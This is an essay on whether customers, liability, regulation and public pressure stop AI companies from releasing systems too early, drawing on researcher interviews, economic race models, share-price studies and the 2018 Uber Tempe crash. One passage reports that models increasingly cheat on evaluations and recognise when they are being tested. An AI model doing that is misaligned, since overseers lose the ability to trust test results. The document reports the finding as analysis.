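# Do society's incentives stop companies from deploying AI before it is ready?

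## What the claim says and which incentives it relies on

A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to decide when to deploy it, which means putting it to real use by the public, business customers or the company's own staff. Deploying too early may hurt people, while waiting too long keeps something useful from them and may lose the market to a rival. Many people, including some AI researchers, think society already punishes companies for deploying too early, so they worry less about that than about waiting too long.

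The strongest version of this view goes roughly like this. A faulty product costs its maker sales, draws lawsuits and spoils a reputation that took years to build. The managers of a competent firm know that, so they test the product, and if the tests turn up a serious fault they wait until engineers have fixed it. Nobody has to be kind for this to work, since self-interest is enough. Nor does the view require that firms never slip. Careless firms exist, but they lose money, and then they either learn or close. OpenAI, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gave the homely example: people wouldn't pay much for a car without working brakes. (OpenAI went on to argue that competition can defeat the incentive.)

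### Who holds it

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. One topic was the alignment argument, which is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The researchers were split, and Gates's summary page, *Interviews*, lists five common reasons for disagreeing with the argument. One is that developers will test AI systems, so people will catch problems and add safeguards before the systems reach the real world. Lukas Trötzmüller and Gates later built an interactive guide to the most frequent objections, introduced in *AI Safety Arguments*. The guide has a separate page on "Test before deploying".

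Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, in 2021, but the researchers chose whether to answer the email. The other five came by recommendation. Gates (2022), in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, described the interviewees as mostly male and mostly senior graduate students in the United States or Europe. Presumably, few of them had ever set a release date. The conversations ran for 40 to 60 minutes, Gates argued back, and some interviewees never reached the later questions. The summary doesn't include a count of how many gave the testing reply, so we can't be more precise than "common".

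The reply also leaves out that after a test finds a fault, somebody has to decide to hold the product back. Gates doubted that companies had the economic incentive to get this right by default, and wondered how good people are at stopping something with "huge amounts of money and power" behind it.

An earlier set of interviews addresses that step more directly. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarizes conversations that AI Impacts, a research group, had with Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. AI Impacts chose these five because they were relatively optimistic, so the interviews illustrate the view but don't show how common it is. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually, small failures to come before very large ones, and developers to learn from the small ones instead of patching over them.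 AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019) records his "extremely rough" estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further action by those most worried about the long-term future.

In his own write-up of the conversations, Shah added that developers have a self-interested reason to be cautious rather than race. Hurrying gives a developer a little more control over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction, and he argued that the gain isn't worth the risk even to that developer. He said he would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if the prize for winning were larger.

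Gleave was less comfortable. He expected researchers to solve safety problems eventually, but Bergal quotes him doubting that they would put much effort into reliable systems "until they're facing really strong external or commercial pressures to do so". On his account, the optimism depends on that pressure. Bergal thought economists and sociologists might be better suited than safety researchers to address the disagreement over whether people fix systems or patch and redeploy them, and suggested looking at cases where people in technology had corrected faults even though it hurt their short-term profits.

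Shah now runs Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of very general AI. In a conversation with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he was still relatively optimistic and gave an example that supports the claim. He said that before any launch, the company tests whether a model will do things like help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and doesn't launch it if the results are bad enough. This is first-hand evidence, though from an employee. He also advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic", even though they care, because each change to a model can interfere with a hundred other requirements, so they manage only a few safety improvements at a time.

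Testing has become harder since Gates's interviews. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, as saying that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being evaluated. The testing reply depends on a system behaving in use as it did in the test.

### Four ways a penalty can reach a firm

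Most people think first of customers and investors. Diners who fall ill at a restaurant don't come back. For this to restrain an AI company, buyers must be able to see the fault before they pay or soon after, and have another product to switch to. Investors must expect the lost sales to be large enough to matter. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, made a strong case for this incentive to Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he told them that the main barrier to wider use of AI is that people don't trust it, so making it safer would also help sell it. But general distrust of AI rewards a careful firm only if buyers can tell which firms are careful. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives a reason to think they often can't: companies test systems on narrow tasks and then make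 sweeping claims about abilities such as reasoning.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A shopkeeper mops up a spill because a customer who slips can sue. Insurance can add a cost before anyone slips, because an insurer that fears a claim can raise the premium or refuse cover. For liability to work on AI companies, the victim must be able to trace the harm to the product, a court must hold the maker responsible, and the maker must have the money to pay. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a firm too little, because any damage beyond what would bankrupt it costs it nothing more.

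Regulation works through either prior approval or after-the-fact enforcement. Under prior approval, nobody may use a product until an authority has licensed it, just as a learner has to pass a driving test before driving alone. This works if the authority knows what to test for and has the power to refuse. After-the-fact enforcement punishes or stops violations through fines, like those for speeding, and through recalls, bans and lawsuits by the state. It requires that officials notice the breach and act while the product still matters, with a penalty bigger than the profit, since a company can treat a smaller fine as a running cost.

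Public pressure is the loosest of the four incentives. For example, neighbours complain about the smell from a factory, the local paper prints the story, and the owner fits a filter. Employees can also apply pressure from inside by objecting, resigning or talking to reporters. Public pressure works only if someone outside management learns of the fault, enough people care, and the firm needs their goodwill. In AI, information about flaws often doesn't spread far. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, described how people who found a flaw in an AI system kept quiet because they didn't know whom to tell, emailed a single company, or posted it on social media. Researchers who looked for flaws also had no legal protection.

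Apart from prior approval, these channels mostly take effect after the product is released. They can prevent harm only if managers foresee the penalty and give it weight. In economists' models of that choice, the firm compares the gain from releasing early with the penalty, discounted for the chance that it never comes and for the years before it does.

### Why the incentives may be weaker for AI

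In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, explain why these incentives might work badly in their own industry. They start from the standard economics of product safety. If markets worked well, and customers and companies knew exactly how much harm a product would do, firms would invest the right amount in safety. Real markets fall short of that, and liability law and regulation exist partly to make up the difference. The researchers argue that AI companies face the same incentives as other companies, but in weaker form.

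Much of the weakness in these incentives comes from poor information. Customers can't inspect a complex machine-learning model, and waiting to see what goes wrong helps little if the damage is irreversible. The developer may not know about a fault either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. This is a problem for the strongest form of the claim, which assumes that the firm knows about the fault. An overconfident company can release a dangerous system in good faith, and a regulator with the same poor information may be too strict or too lax.

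Unsafe products can also harm people who didn't buy them. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Economists use the term externality for harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. Askell and colleagues expect AI to produce many externalities. Bias in software that scores defendants before trial, for example, hurts the defendants, who didn't buy the software. If AI-generated material erodes trust in what people read online, courts can't easily hold one company responsible for the loss. A large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Regulation could address these problems, but it moves slowly and needs technical knowledge that governments tend to lack, and companies can relocate.

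Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and each wants to finish first. If one cuts its safety testing to go faster, its chance of winning rises and its rivals' chances fall, so the rivals cut their testing too. They end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Each company would have preferred that everyone stay careful, but each does better by cutting, given what it expects the others to do. Companies can be caught in this collective action problem without being greedy or stupid.

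I think this can be consistent with Shah's argument that racing is a bad trade, because the two arguments concern different harms. In Shah's argument, a company that races risks its own extinction along with everyone else's. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice, the developer keeps the gain from speed and a stranger bears most of the harm. Shah could therefore be right about the worst outcomes, even if the incentive he describes offers little protection against ordinary ones.

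Askell and colleagues say their argument applies only where being first carries at least a moderate advantage, and they cite research which finds that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's work and wait for the rules to settle. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, in order to examine a bad case. The paper has no data on what AI companies released or held back. Later writing has mostly repeated the diagnosis. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) list race pressure and corporate indifference among the things that make every AI risk worse. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the word "competent", arguing that cutting corners is common in AI and that even the less reckless companies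 don't have the technical problems under control.

### The comparison with medicines

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and customers together have made drug makers bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. Drug makers need approval before they can sell a drug, so a company can't reach the market sooner by skipping trials, because it would have nothing to show the regulator. We can't tell from this example how much approval would do alone, since drug makers face the other pressures as well.

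Some AI developers have asked for something similar. The page on reckless companies quotes testimony to Congress in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes and said they should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. Anthropic's *Third-party testing* predicts that the law will eventually require outside testing of widely deployed models, while conceding that it isn't obvious what tests would be appropriate yet. A rule that binds every competitor is what one would want if one were stuck in the race described above. (It is also what one would want if one could afford the tests and smaller rivals couldn't, and Anthropic says the burden should not be so great as to disadvantage small companies.)

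The comparison with drug approval fails because it is unclear what an authority would be approving. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, quoted in the institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, pointed out that researchers test a drug for a particular illness, at a particular dose, in a particular type of patient, and that nobody judges it safe in general. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent of an illness or a dose to define such a test.

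### The case for releasing early

That difficulty is also an argument against waiting. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* finds that risks become easier to see and assess once a technology has a particular use. If so, some faults won't show up in the laboratory however long a company waits, and a limited release is the way to find them. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind can respond to problems it sees in use, mostly by changing filters around the model, which is much easier than changing the model itself. He also thinks that safety advocates put too much weight on tests before deployment, except when testing a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot between versions.

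The public also learns from early release. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay, describes this as an upside of reckless deployment. Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved alarmingly, got wide press coverage, and seems to have made some sceptics take the dangers more seriously.

Delaying a product also harms the people who would have benefited from it in the meantime, and they rarely sue. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* includes the claim that human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The number is a guess about something that didn't happen, and a reader disputed it in the comments, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

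This works best when early failures are small and reversible and the developer hears about them, and it works badly when the first failure is a death. Any company that wants to release a product also has a reason to make this argument.

### What "unready" means

How we define "unready" can easily determine the answer. If a system is ready whenever its maker decides to release it, no company ever releases too early. If any system that later hurts someone was unready, the same is true of nearly every product, including cars and aspirin. Askell and colleagues call a system responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks and accept the evidence behind the estimates of those risks. This standard is sensible, but it omits what people lose by waiting.

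A better definition is that a system is unready if the expected harm of releasing it now, to everyone including customers, bystanders and the firm, exceeds the benefit of releasing it now rather than later. Expected harm is judged on the evidence obtainable at the time, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a release was premature. A system can have faults and still be ready. A translation app that garbles one menu in fifty is probably ready, while an app that misreads one prescription in fifty almost certainly isn't. The definition doesn't refer to the firm's profit, so it leaves open whether releasing an unready system can be profitable. People will often disagree about whether the harm exceeds the benefit, particularly when the benefits are spread thinly and the harm is concentrated on a few.

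The evidence on this claim is also biased toward public failures, because a company that quietly holds back a bad product makes no headlines. Counting known failures would therefore make the incentives look weaker than they are. It is more useful to examine particular decisions, including decisions to wait, and ask the same questions of each: who knew of the fault and when; which channel, if any, acted on the firm; whether it acted before the harm or only afterwards; and what the firm lost compared with what it gained, or hoped to gain, by deploying early.

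## When a firm gains by releasing early: economic models and share prices

Economists study a release decision by comparing what the firm gains with what it expects to lose. Suppose a company has built a system that it could release today and earn $300 million. Suppose also that the release is worth $300 million to society, before counting any harm. The system may fail, and a failure would do $10 billion of harm. Courts, regulators and angry customers would make the company bear 20% of that, or $2 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

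The company profits from releasing if the gain, V, is greater than s × p × H, where p is the probability of failure, H is the harm and s is the company's share of the harm. With these numbers, it releases whenever p is below 15%. Society bears all of the harm, so it gains only if V is greater than p × H, which requires p to be below 3%.

If p is 20%, the company rightly keeps the system back, and if p is 1%, it releases the system and everyone is better off. Between 3% and 15%, the company expects to gain from releasing the system, but society expects to lose. At 10%, for example, the company expects to make $100 million after paying its share of the harm, while society as a whole expects to lose $700 million.

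Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this range the "dangerous valley". A system in the valley is safe enough for the company to profit from releasing it, but the release would still do society more harm than good in expectation. The paper's main concern is that safety work can push a system into the valley. Suppose engineers cut p from 20% to 10%. The company wouldn't have released the system at 20%, so nobody would have been hurt. At 10% it does, at an expected loss to society of $700 million. The system leaves the valley only if further work cuts p to below 3%.

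This complicates the reply Gates heard from AI researchers, that developers will test their systems and add safeguards. A company can do both, fix half of the problem, and release the system because of that partial fix.

Guest and colleagues assume that the developer has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk, and they note that a developer without one could enter the valley unknowingly. A company that believes p is 2% when it is really 10% will release the system even if it has to pay for all of the harm. Raising s doesn't correct that error, though it gives the company a reason to check its estimate. They suggest licensing as a remedy for the valley. A government gets less of the profit than the company does, so its cutoff might be closer to society's, but they point out that regulators can have a dangerous valley of their own.

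### How much of the harm the firm should bear

Raising s can close the valley in this example only because the company and society have the same gain. If the company had to pay for all of the harm, its cutoff would fall from 15% to 3%, the same as society's. In practice, customers usually get more out of a product than they pay for it, and the company doesn't receive that extra benefit.

Suppose the system is worth an additional $300 million to customers. Society now gains $600 million from a release that works, and its cutoff rises to 6%. A company that has to pay for all of the harm still has a cutoff of 3%. If p is 4%, it holds back a system whose release would leave society $200 million better off. Liability has caused the opposite error by making the firm wait too long. The right share of the harm for the company to pay is 50%, which puts both cutoffs at 6%.

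*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives the general rule that a firm without competitors should be liable for the harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the consumers' benefit as a multiple of the firm's profit. If liability is higher than this, the firm waits too long, and if it is lower, the firm releases too soon. Full liability would therefore delay release too long for a product that gives its users a lot and its maker little. People who think AI companies are too cautious and people who think they are reckless can agree on the economics but disagree about how much of the benefit and how much of the harm goes to people other than the firm.

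The rule also requires that the firm can pay. Consider a company worth $800 billion whose system could do $5 trillion of damage. If a court ordered it to pay for everything, it would be bankrupt after the first $800 billion, so its share of the damage can't exceed 16% under any law. The limit covers lost customers as well as damages, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

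If releasing the system is worth $10 billion, this company gains as long as the probability of failure is below 1.25%, while society gains only if it is below 0.2%. If the possible damage rises to $50 trillion, society's cutoff falls to 0.02%, but the company's stays at 1.25% because it has nothing more to lose.

This is the judgment-proof limit, and it matters when the harm is very large or the firm is very small. The $800 billion company could easily pay for the $10 billion failure in the first example, but a start-up worth $1 billion could pay for only a tenth of it. Insurance would raise the limit only if an insurer agreed to cover losses of that size.

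### Adding a rival

In the first example, p is 10% and the company bears 20% of the harm. The company could reduce p to 2% by testing for several more months. If it had no competitor, the delay would cost it little, because the customers would still be there when it finished. But a rival is about to release a similar product, and the company expects to lose $200 million in sales if it waits.

The tests would reduce the expected harm by 8% of $10 billion, or $800 million. The company would bear a fifth of that harm, so the tests would save it $160 million. It skips them, even though it has judged the risk correctly, because they would cost it $200 million in lost sales. Society loses the full $800 million benefit if the customers who leave would get an equally good and safe product from the rival. Even if the lost sales were a complete loss to society, the tests would still be worth $600 million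 to it.

The company would run the tests if its share of the harm passed 25%. It would also run them at its present share if waiting cost it less than $160 million. Either a larger penalty or a smaller advantage from releasing early could therefore lead to more testing.

This example treats the rival's decision as fixed, but in reality the rival makes the same calculation. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing and release it in the second. A release shows whether the technology is safe. If it isn't, it does harm once and the firm withdraws it. If only one firm releases early and its product turns out to be safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

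We can put numbers into their formulas. Suppose that the market is worth $300 million a period to firms with safe products, that each product has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe product serving the whole market costs its maker $3 billion. Tests catch every fault, so an early release teaches a firm nothing that it couldn't learn by testing. A firm that goes first keeps 70% of the market, and the firms care equally about both periods. The expected profits, in millions of dollars, are roughly these:

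| | Rival waits and tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits and tests | 149 | 100 |
| Firm releases early | 167 | 134 |

The firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both release early and each expects to earn $134 million, when each could have expected $149 million if both had waited. This race to the bottom leaves both firms worse off, even without counting the harm to anyone else.

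If a firm that releases early would keep only 60% of the market, neither firm gains by releasing early while the other waits. But a firm that expects its rival to release early does better to do the same. Both waiting and both rushing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm believes about the other. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both rush, a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. With these numbers, both firms wait once the early firm's share falls below about 56%.

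A race is also more likely if the two technologies are similar. When one is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to end up sharing the market and a head start is worth more. Choi and colleagues think this describes AI, where most companies build on a few similar models.

Choi and colleagues' model can also produce too few early releases. If tests are poor and the two products are likely to have the same faults, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal any problems. Both may then hold back, which could look like caution, even though they would make more money between them by both releasing early. But where the harm to society is large, the model shows that society generally does best if neither firm releases in the first period, so the waiting may not be bad for everyone else.

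This result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can withdraw a bad product, which limits the harm to one period and makes an early release a useful experiment. If the firm can't withdraw the product, as when it has let anyone download the system, it learns about the fault too late to avoid the damage.

### Standards and waiting periods

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that develop similar systems and can release them at any date. The paper is a preprint that its author labels preliminary and incomplete. In the model, the systems get better and less harmful the longer the firms work on them, though each extra month helps less than the one before. Firms lose by waiting because later profits are worth less and the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market.

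Qi concludes that both firms release earlier than a single firm would, and earlier than is best for society. The second conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions. The firms' profits don't include harm, which amounts to setting s at zero, so even a firm with no rival ignores it. We therefore can't learn from the paper whether liability or reputation would be enough to slow the firms down.

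Qi's derivation also seems to have a gap. At the date when both firms release in the model, a firm that expected its rival to release would earn more by waiting and releasing later. One early release and one later release would be a more plausible outcome. The leader would still release too soon, but the claim that both firms do needs more support.

Qi finds that a minimum quality standard can produce the best release date, because a firm can't gain by being early with a system that fails the standard. Setting the standard too high causes too much delay. But a compulsory waiting period makes things worse. Suppose a firm would have released its system after 12 months, and the government now requires three months between announcing a finished system and releasing it. To keep its place in the race, the firm announces after nine months. The system still reaches the public after 12 months, but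 the firm has spent only nine months working on it.

This result depends on Qi's assumption that the firm stops improving the system after announcing it. Qi compares this to drug approval, where the company can't change the drug during the review. If the firm could keep fixing faults during the three months, the system would still get 12 months of work, and outsiders would have time to examine it. So the result is an argument against freezing the product during the wait. A review that makes the firm fix what the reviewers find is closer to a quality standard.

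One problem with a standard is that somebody has to write it. Qi notes that the technical standards for the European Union's AI Act have run late, and suggests that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice. The comparison with drug approval had the same problem.

Both models rely on a first-mover advantage. If being early brought no extra customers, the firms in Choi and colleagues' model would not race. Qi's firms would not race either, but they would still release too early because they ignore the harm. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect an advantage in AI. A company with more users collects more data to improve its system, a company with better internal models can build the next one faster, and people dislike switching once an assistant knows their habits. They also cite work arguing that the data advantage may be weaker where rivals can get similar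 data or where improvement soon levels off. Neither paper estimates the size of the advantage. Askell and colleagues had already warned that latecomers often do better.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push firms the other way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty.

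The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safe. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms decide how much to spend on further safety training, and finally they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. Because accidents cost money, a firm with fewer of them has lower costs than its rivals and can take business from them. Those sales are a gain for the firm, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer from one firm to another.

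The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety. In the basic model it pays nothing when a chatbot misbehaves, and it benefits from safety only because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. Bargaining leaves part of the value it creates with the agencies, so it may spend too little, judged by both industry profit and Tsoy's measure of economic welfare. Tsoy finds a similar result when the provider is liable. A legal minimum level of safety raises spending, but a strict minimum lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

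Tsoy's model differs from the race models in who bears the harm. Its accidents cost the firm money, so competition gives the firm a reason to prevent them. In Qi's model, harm costs the firms nothing, and competition only makes them hurry. Real products probably cause both kinds of harm. A travel chatbot that annoys its users will lose them, but a chatbot that helps its users deceive other people may keep them.

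Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only common, smaller errors that more training can reduce. Firms can also spend more than is best for the industry and still spend too little for society, because they care about harm to outsiders only when it leads to a penalty or damages their reputation. Within those limits, the model supports part of the claim that incentives restrain companies. It suggests that incentives should work best for visible, frequent faults in products whose customers can switch to another seller.

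### If developers would share in the catastrophe

A common reply is Shah's argument that racing is bad even for the developer who wins, because the developer would suffer the catastrophe too. If that is right, courts aren't needed to deter racing, and the judgment-proof limit doesn't matter.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that can be used to test the reply. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be, from no precautions to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely a disaster is. Winning without a disaster is worth one to the winner, and a disaster is worth zero to every team, including the winner.

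The teams may also care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e. If e is zero, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and if e is one, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that takes slightly less care is slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The greater its enmity, the more it values winning. Teams cut precautions until the gain from a better chance of winning balances the added risk of disaster. With n teams of enmity e and abilities ranging from zero to μ, the effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that number is one or more.

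When there are two teams and μ equals one, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in ability. If enmity is at its maximum, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. The teams take this risk even though they all know about it and would all suffer the disaster.

But if the two teams' enmity falls to one half, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. The prospect of sharing in a disaster is therefore enough to keep developers careful, as the reply claims, if they don't mind much who wins, if there are few of them, or if cutting precautions gains them little. It isn't enough if each would rather take a large risk than see a particular rival succeed. This fits Shah's own caveat about the size of the prize.

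Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams at maximum enmity and μ equal to one, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when each team learns its own ability, whether or not it also learns its rival's. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble, and a leader has more reason to hurry if it knows its rival is close. This complicates the case for companies publishing more about what their systems can do, although the model covers only information about who is ahead, not about whether a system is safe.

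In this very simple model, the race happens once, nobody learns from small failures along the way, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. The teams also know how precautions affect the risk, whereas real developers disagree about whether such a disaster is likely at all. A developer who thinks the chance is close to zero won't be more careful just because it would suffer from the disaster too.

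### What share prices can measure

The models show when releasing early would be profitable, but what failures cost the firms responsible has to be measured. For companies with listed shares, researchers can estimate part of the cost with an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return expected without it. They estimate the expected return from the share's usual relationship to the market. If a bank's shares fall by 3% on a day when the market alone would have brought them down by 1%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −2%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them over many events.

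Durongkadej, Hu and Wang studied five American banks and financial services firms that had AI incidents (*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, 2024). The firms' average short-term abnormal return was −21.04%, while the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. If a typical AI failure cost a firm a fifth of its value, most managers would need no other reason to be careful.

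Five firms are too few to show that. Four firms that lost 1.3% each and a fifth that lost everything would give the same average. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other firms. The incidents may have caused this, or firms that were already struggling may have had more incidents.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives a sense of how many failures a study might have used. It combines three public databases and counts 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two thirds come from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor groups news reports and includes hazards as well as actual harm. Many of the incidents presumably involve companies without listed shares, or no company at all, but five firms still can't represent the rest.

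Researchers have much more data on cyber incidents, which resemble AI failures in that a firm's software fails and some of the victims are its customers. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) studied 119 listed firms between 2012 and 2022 and found an average abnormal return of about −0.89% over the three days around the news of an incident. Under the usual statistical test, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large well under 1% of the time.

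Celeny and colleagues then corrected for two problems. Share prices swing more than usual around an event, so a test based on calm periods underestimates the noise. Firms that suffer cyber incidents also tend to be alike, so their shares often move together and don't count as 119 independent observations. After the corrections, the estimated overall effect was still −0.89%, but it was no longer statistically significant, meaning the true effect could be zero. A later preprint from the same team, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, again finds no significant effect across the market.

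Some kinds of incident did seem to lower firms' value. Data breaches cost firms 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and incidents at health companies cost 5.21%, or $1.2 billion. Celeny and colleagues tested many possible explanations, so a few were more likely to look significant by luck. Still, it would make sense for investors to react most when a fault exposes information that customers want kept private.

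A small percentage loss can also be a lot of money. For a company worth $800 billion, 0.89% is about $7 billion, far more than the $2 billion penalty in the first example. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected loss is about $700 million, enough to stop a release that would earn $300 million. For a company worth $10 billion, the same percentage is $89 million, and the expected loss of about $9 million would hardly affect the decision. Whether a percentage loss deters a firm therefore depends on how it compares, in dollars, with what the firm hopes to gain.

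Event studies can miss costs that arrive slowly. Celeny and colleagues cite earlier research that found a loss of 3.5% over the year after a data breach, and other research that found a significant drop only on the day after the announcement. Event studies can also miss costs that investors already expected, because the share price reflects those before anything goes wrong. And they measure only shareholders' losses. If a firm's failure does $10 billion of harm to strangers who can't sue, the share price may barely move, because it reflects the firm's expected profits.

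Share-price reactions to AI news are also hard to measure because news about one company changes the prospects of many others. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its competitor AMD. If researchers use an industry index that includes AMD to predict how Intel's shares should have moved, they will overstate Intel's loss. In other cases, the same problem can hide a loss. Averaging over many events removes some of these errors, but it doesn't help researchers interpret a single drop, such as Alphabet's in February 2023.

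## Driverless cars: Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Society's incentives probably have a better chance of working on driverless cars than on any other AI product. When a driverless car hits someone, there is an injured person, a police report and usually a recording from the car's sensors. A lawyer can identify both the victim and the maker, and in California an official can withdraw the company's permit. If companies still put unready cars on the road, we should expect them to show less restraint with products whose harm is harder to see.

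Customers have limited influence here because the crashes that did the most damage to Uber, Cruise and Tesla hurt people outside the car. Those people weren't customers, so they couldn't have protected themselves by choosing another brand.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

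The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes without assigning legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then as an unknown object. It switched between those labels several times, then classified her as a bicycle with 2.6 seconds left.

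Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or, when a label lasted long enough, travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The car still didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency, because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The employee got no warning during that second. When it ended, the software calculated that braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes whenever its software was driving. The car hit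 Herzberg at 39 mph.

The employee had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also traced the distraction to what it called Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars.

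Uber knew about much of the danger. Cameras filmed the operators, and although managers rarely checked the recordings, they caught 18 operators using phones against the rules between April 2017 and February 2018. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, because it trained operators with motorised dummies that did so. But nobody had the full-time job of working out what would happen when a car with a distracted operator and its emergency brakes turned off approached a jaywalker.

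Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later. The state had no process for reviewing such tests before they began, and the NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car, left the Volvo's own safety systems on, and removed the one-second wait. Uber also ran a simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. That result deserves some caution because Uber ran the simulation itself. Most of these precautions were cheap and available before the crash, so Uber could have tested more safely without giving up on driverless cars.

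Prosecutors charged the Uber employee operating the car, but not the company. County prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was indicted in 2020 for negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum.

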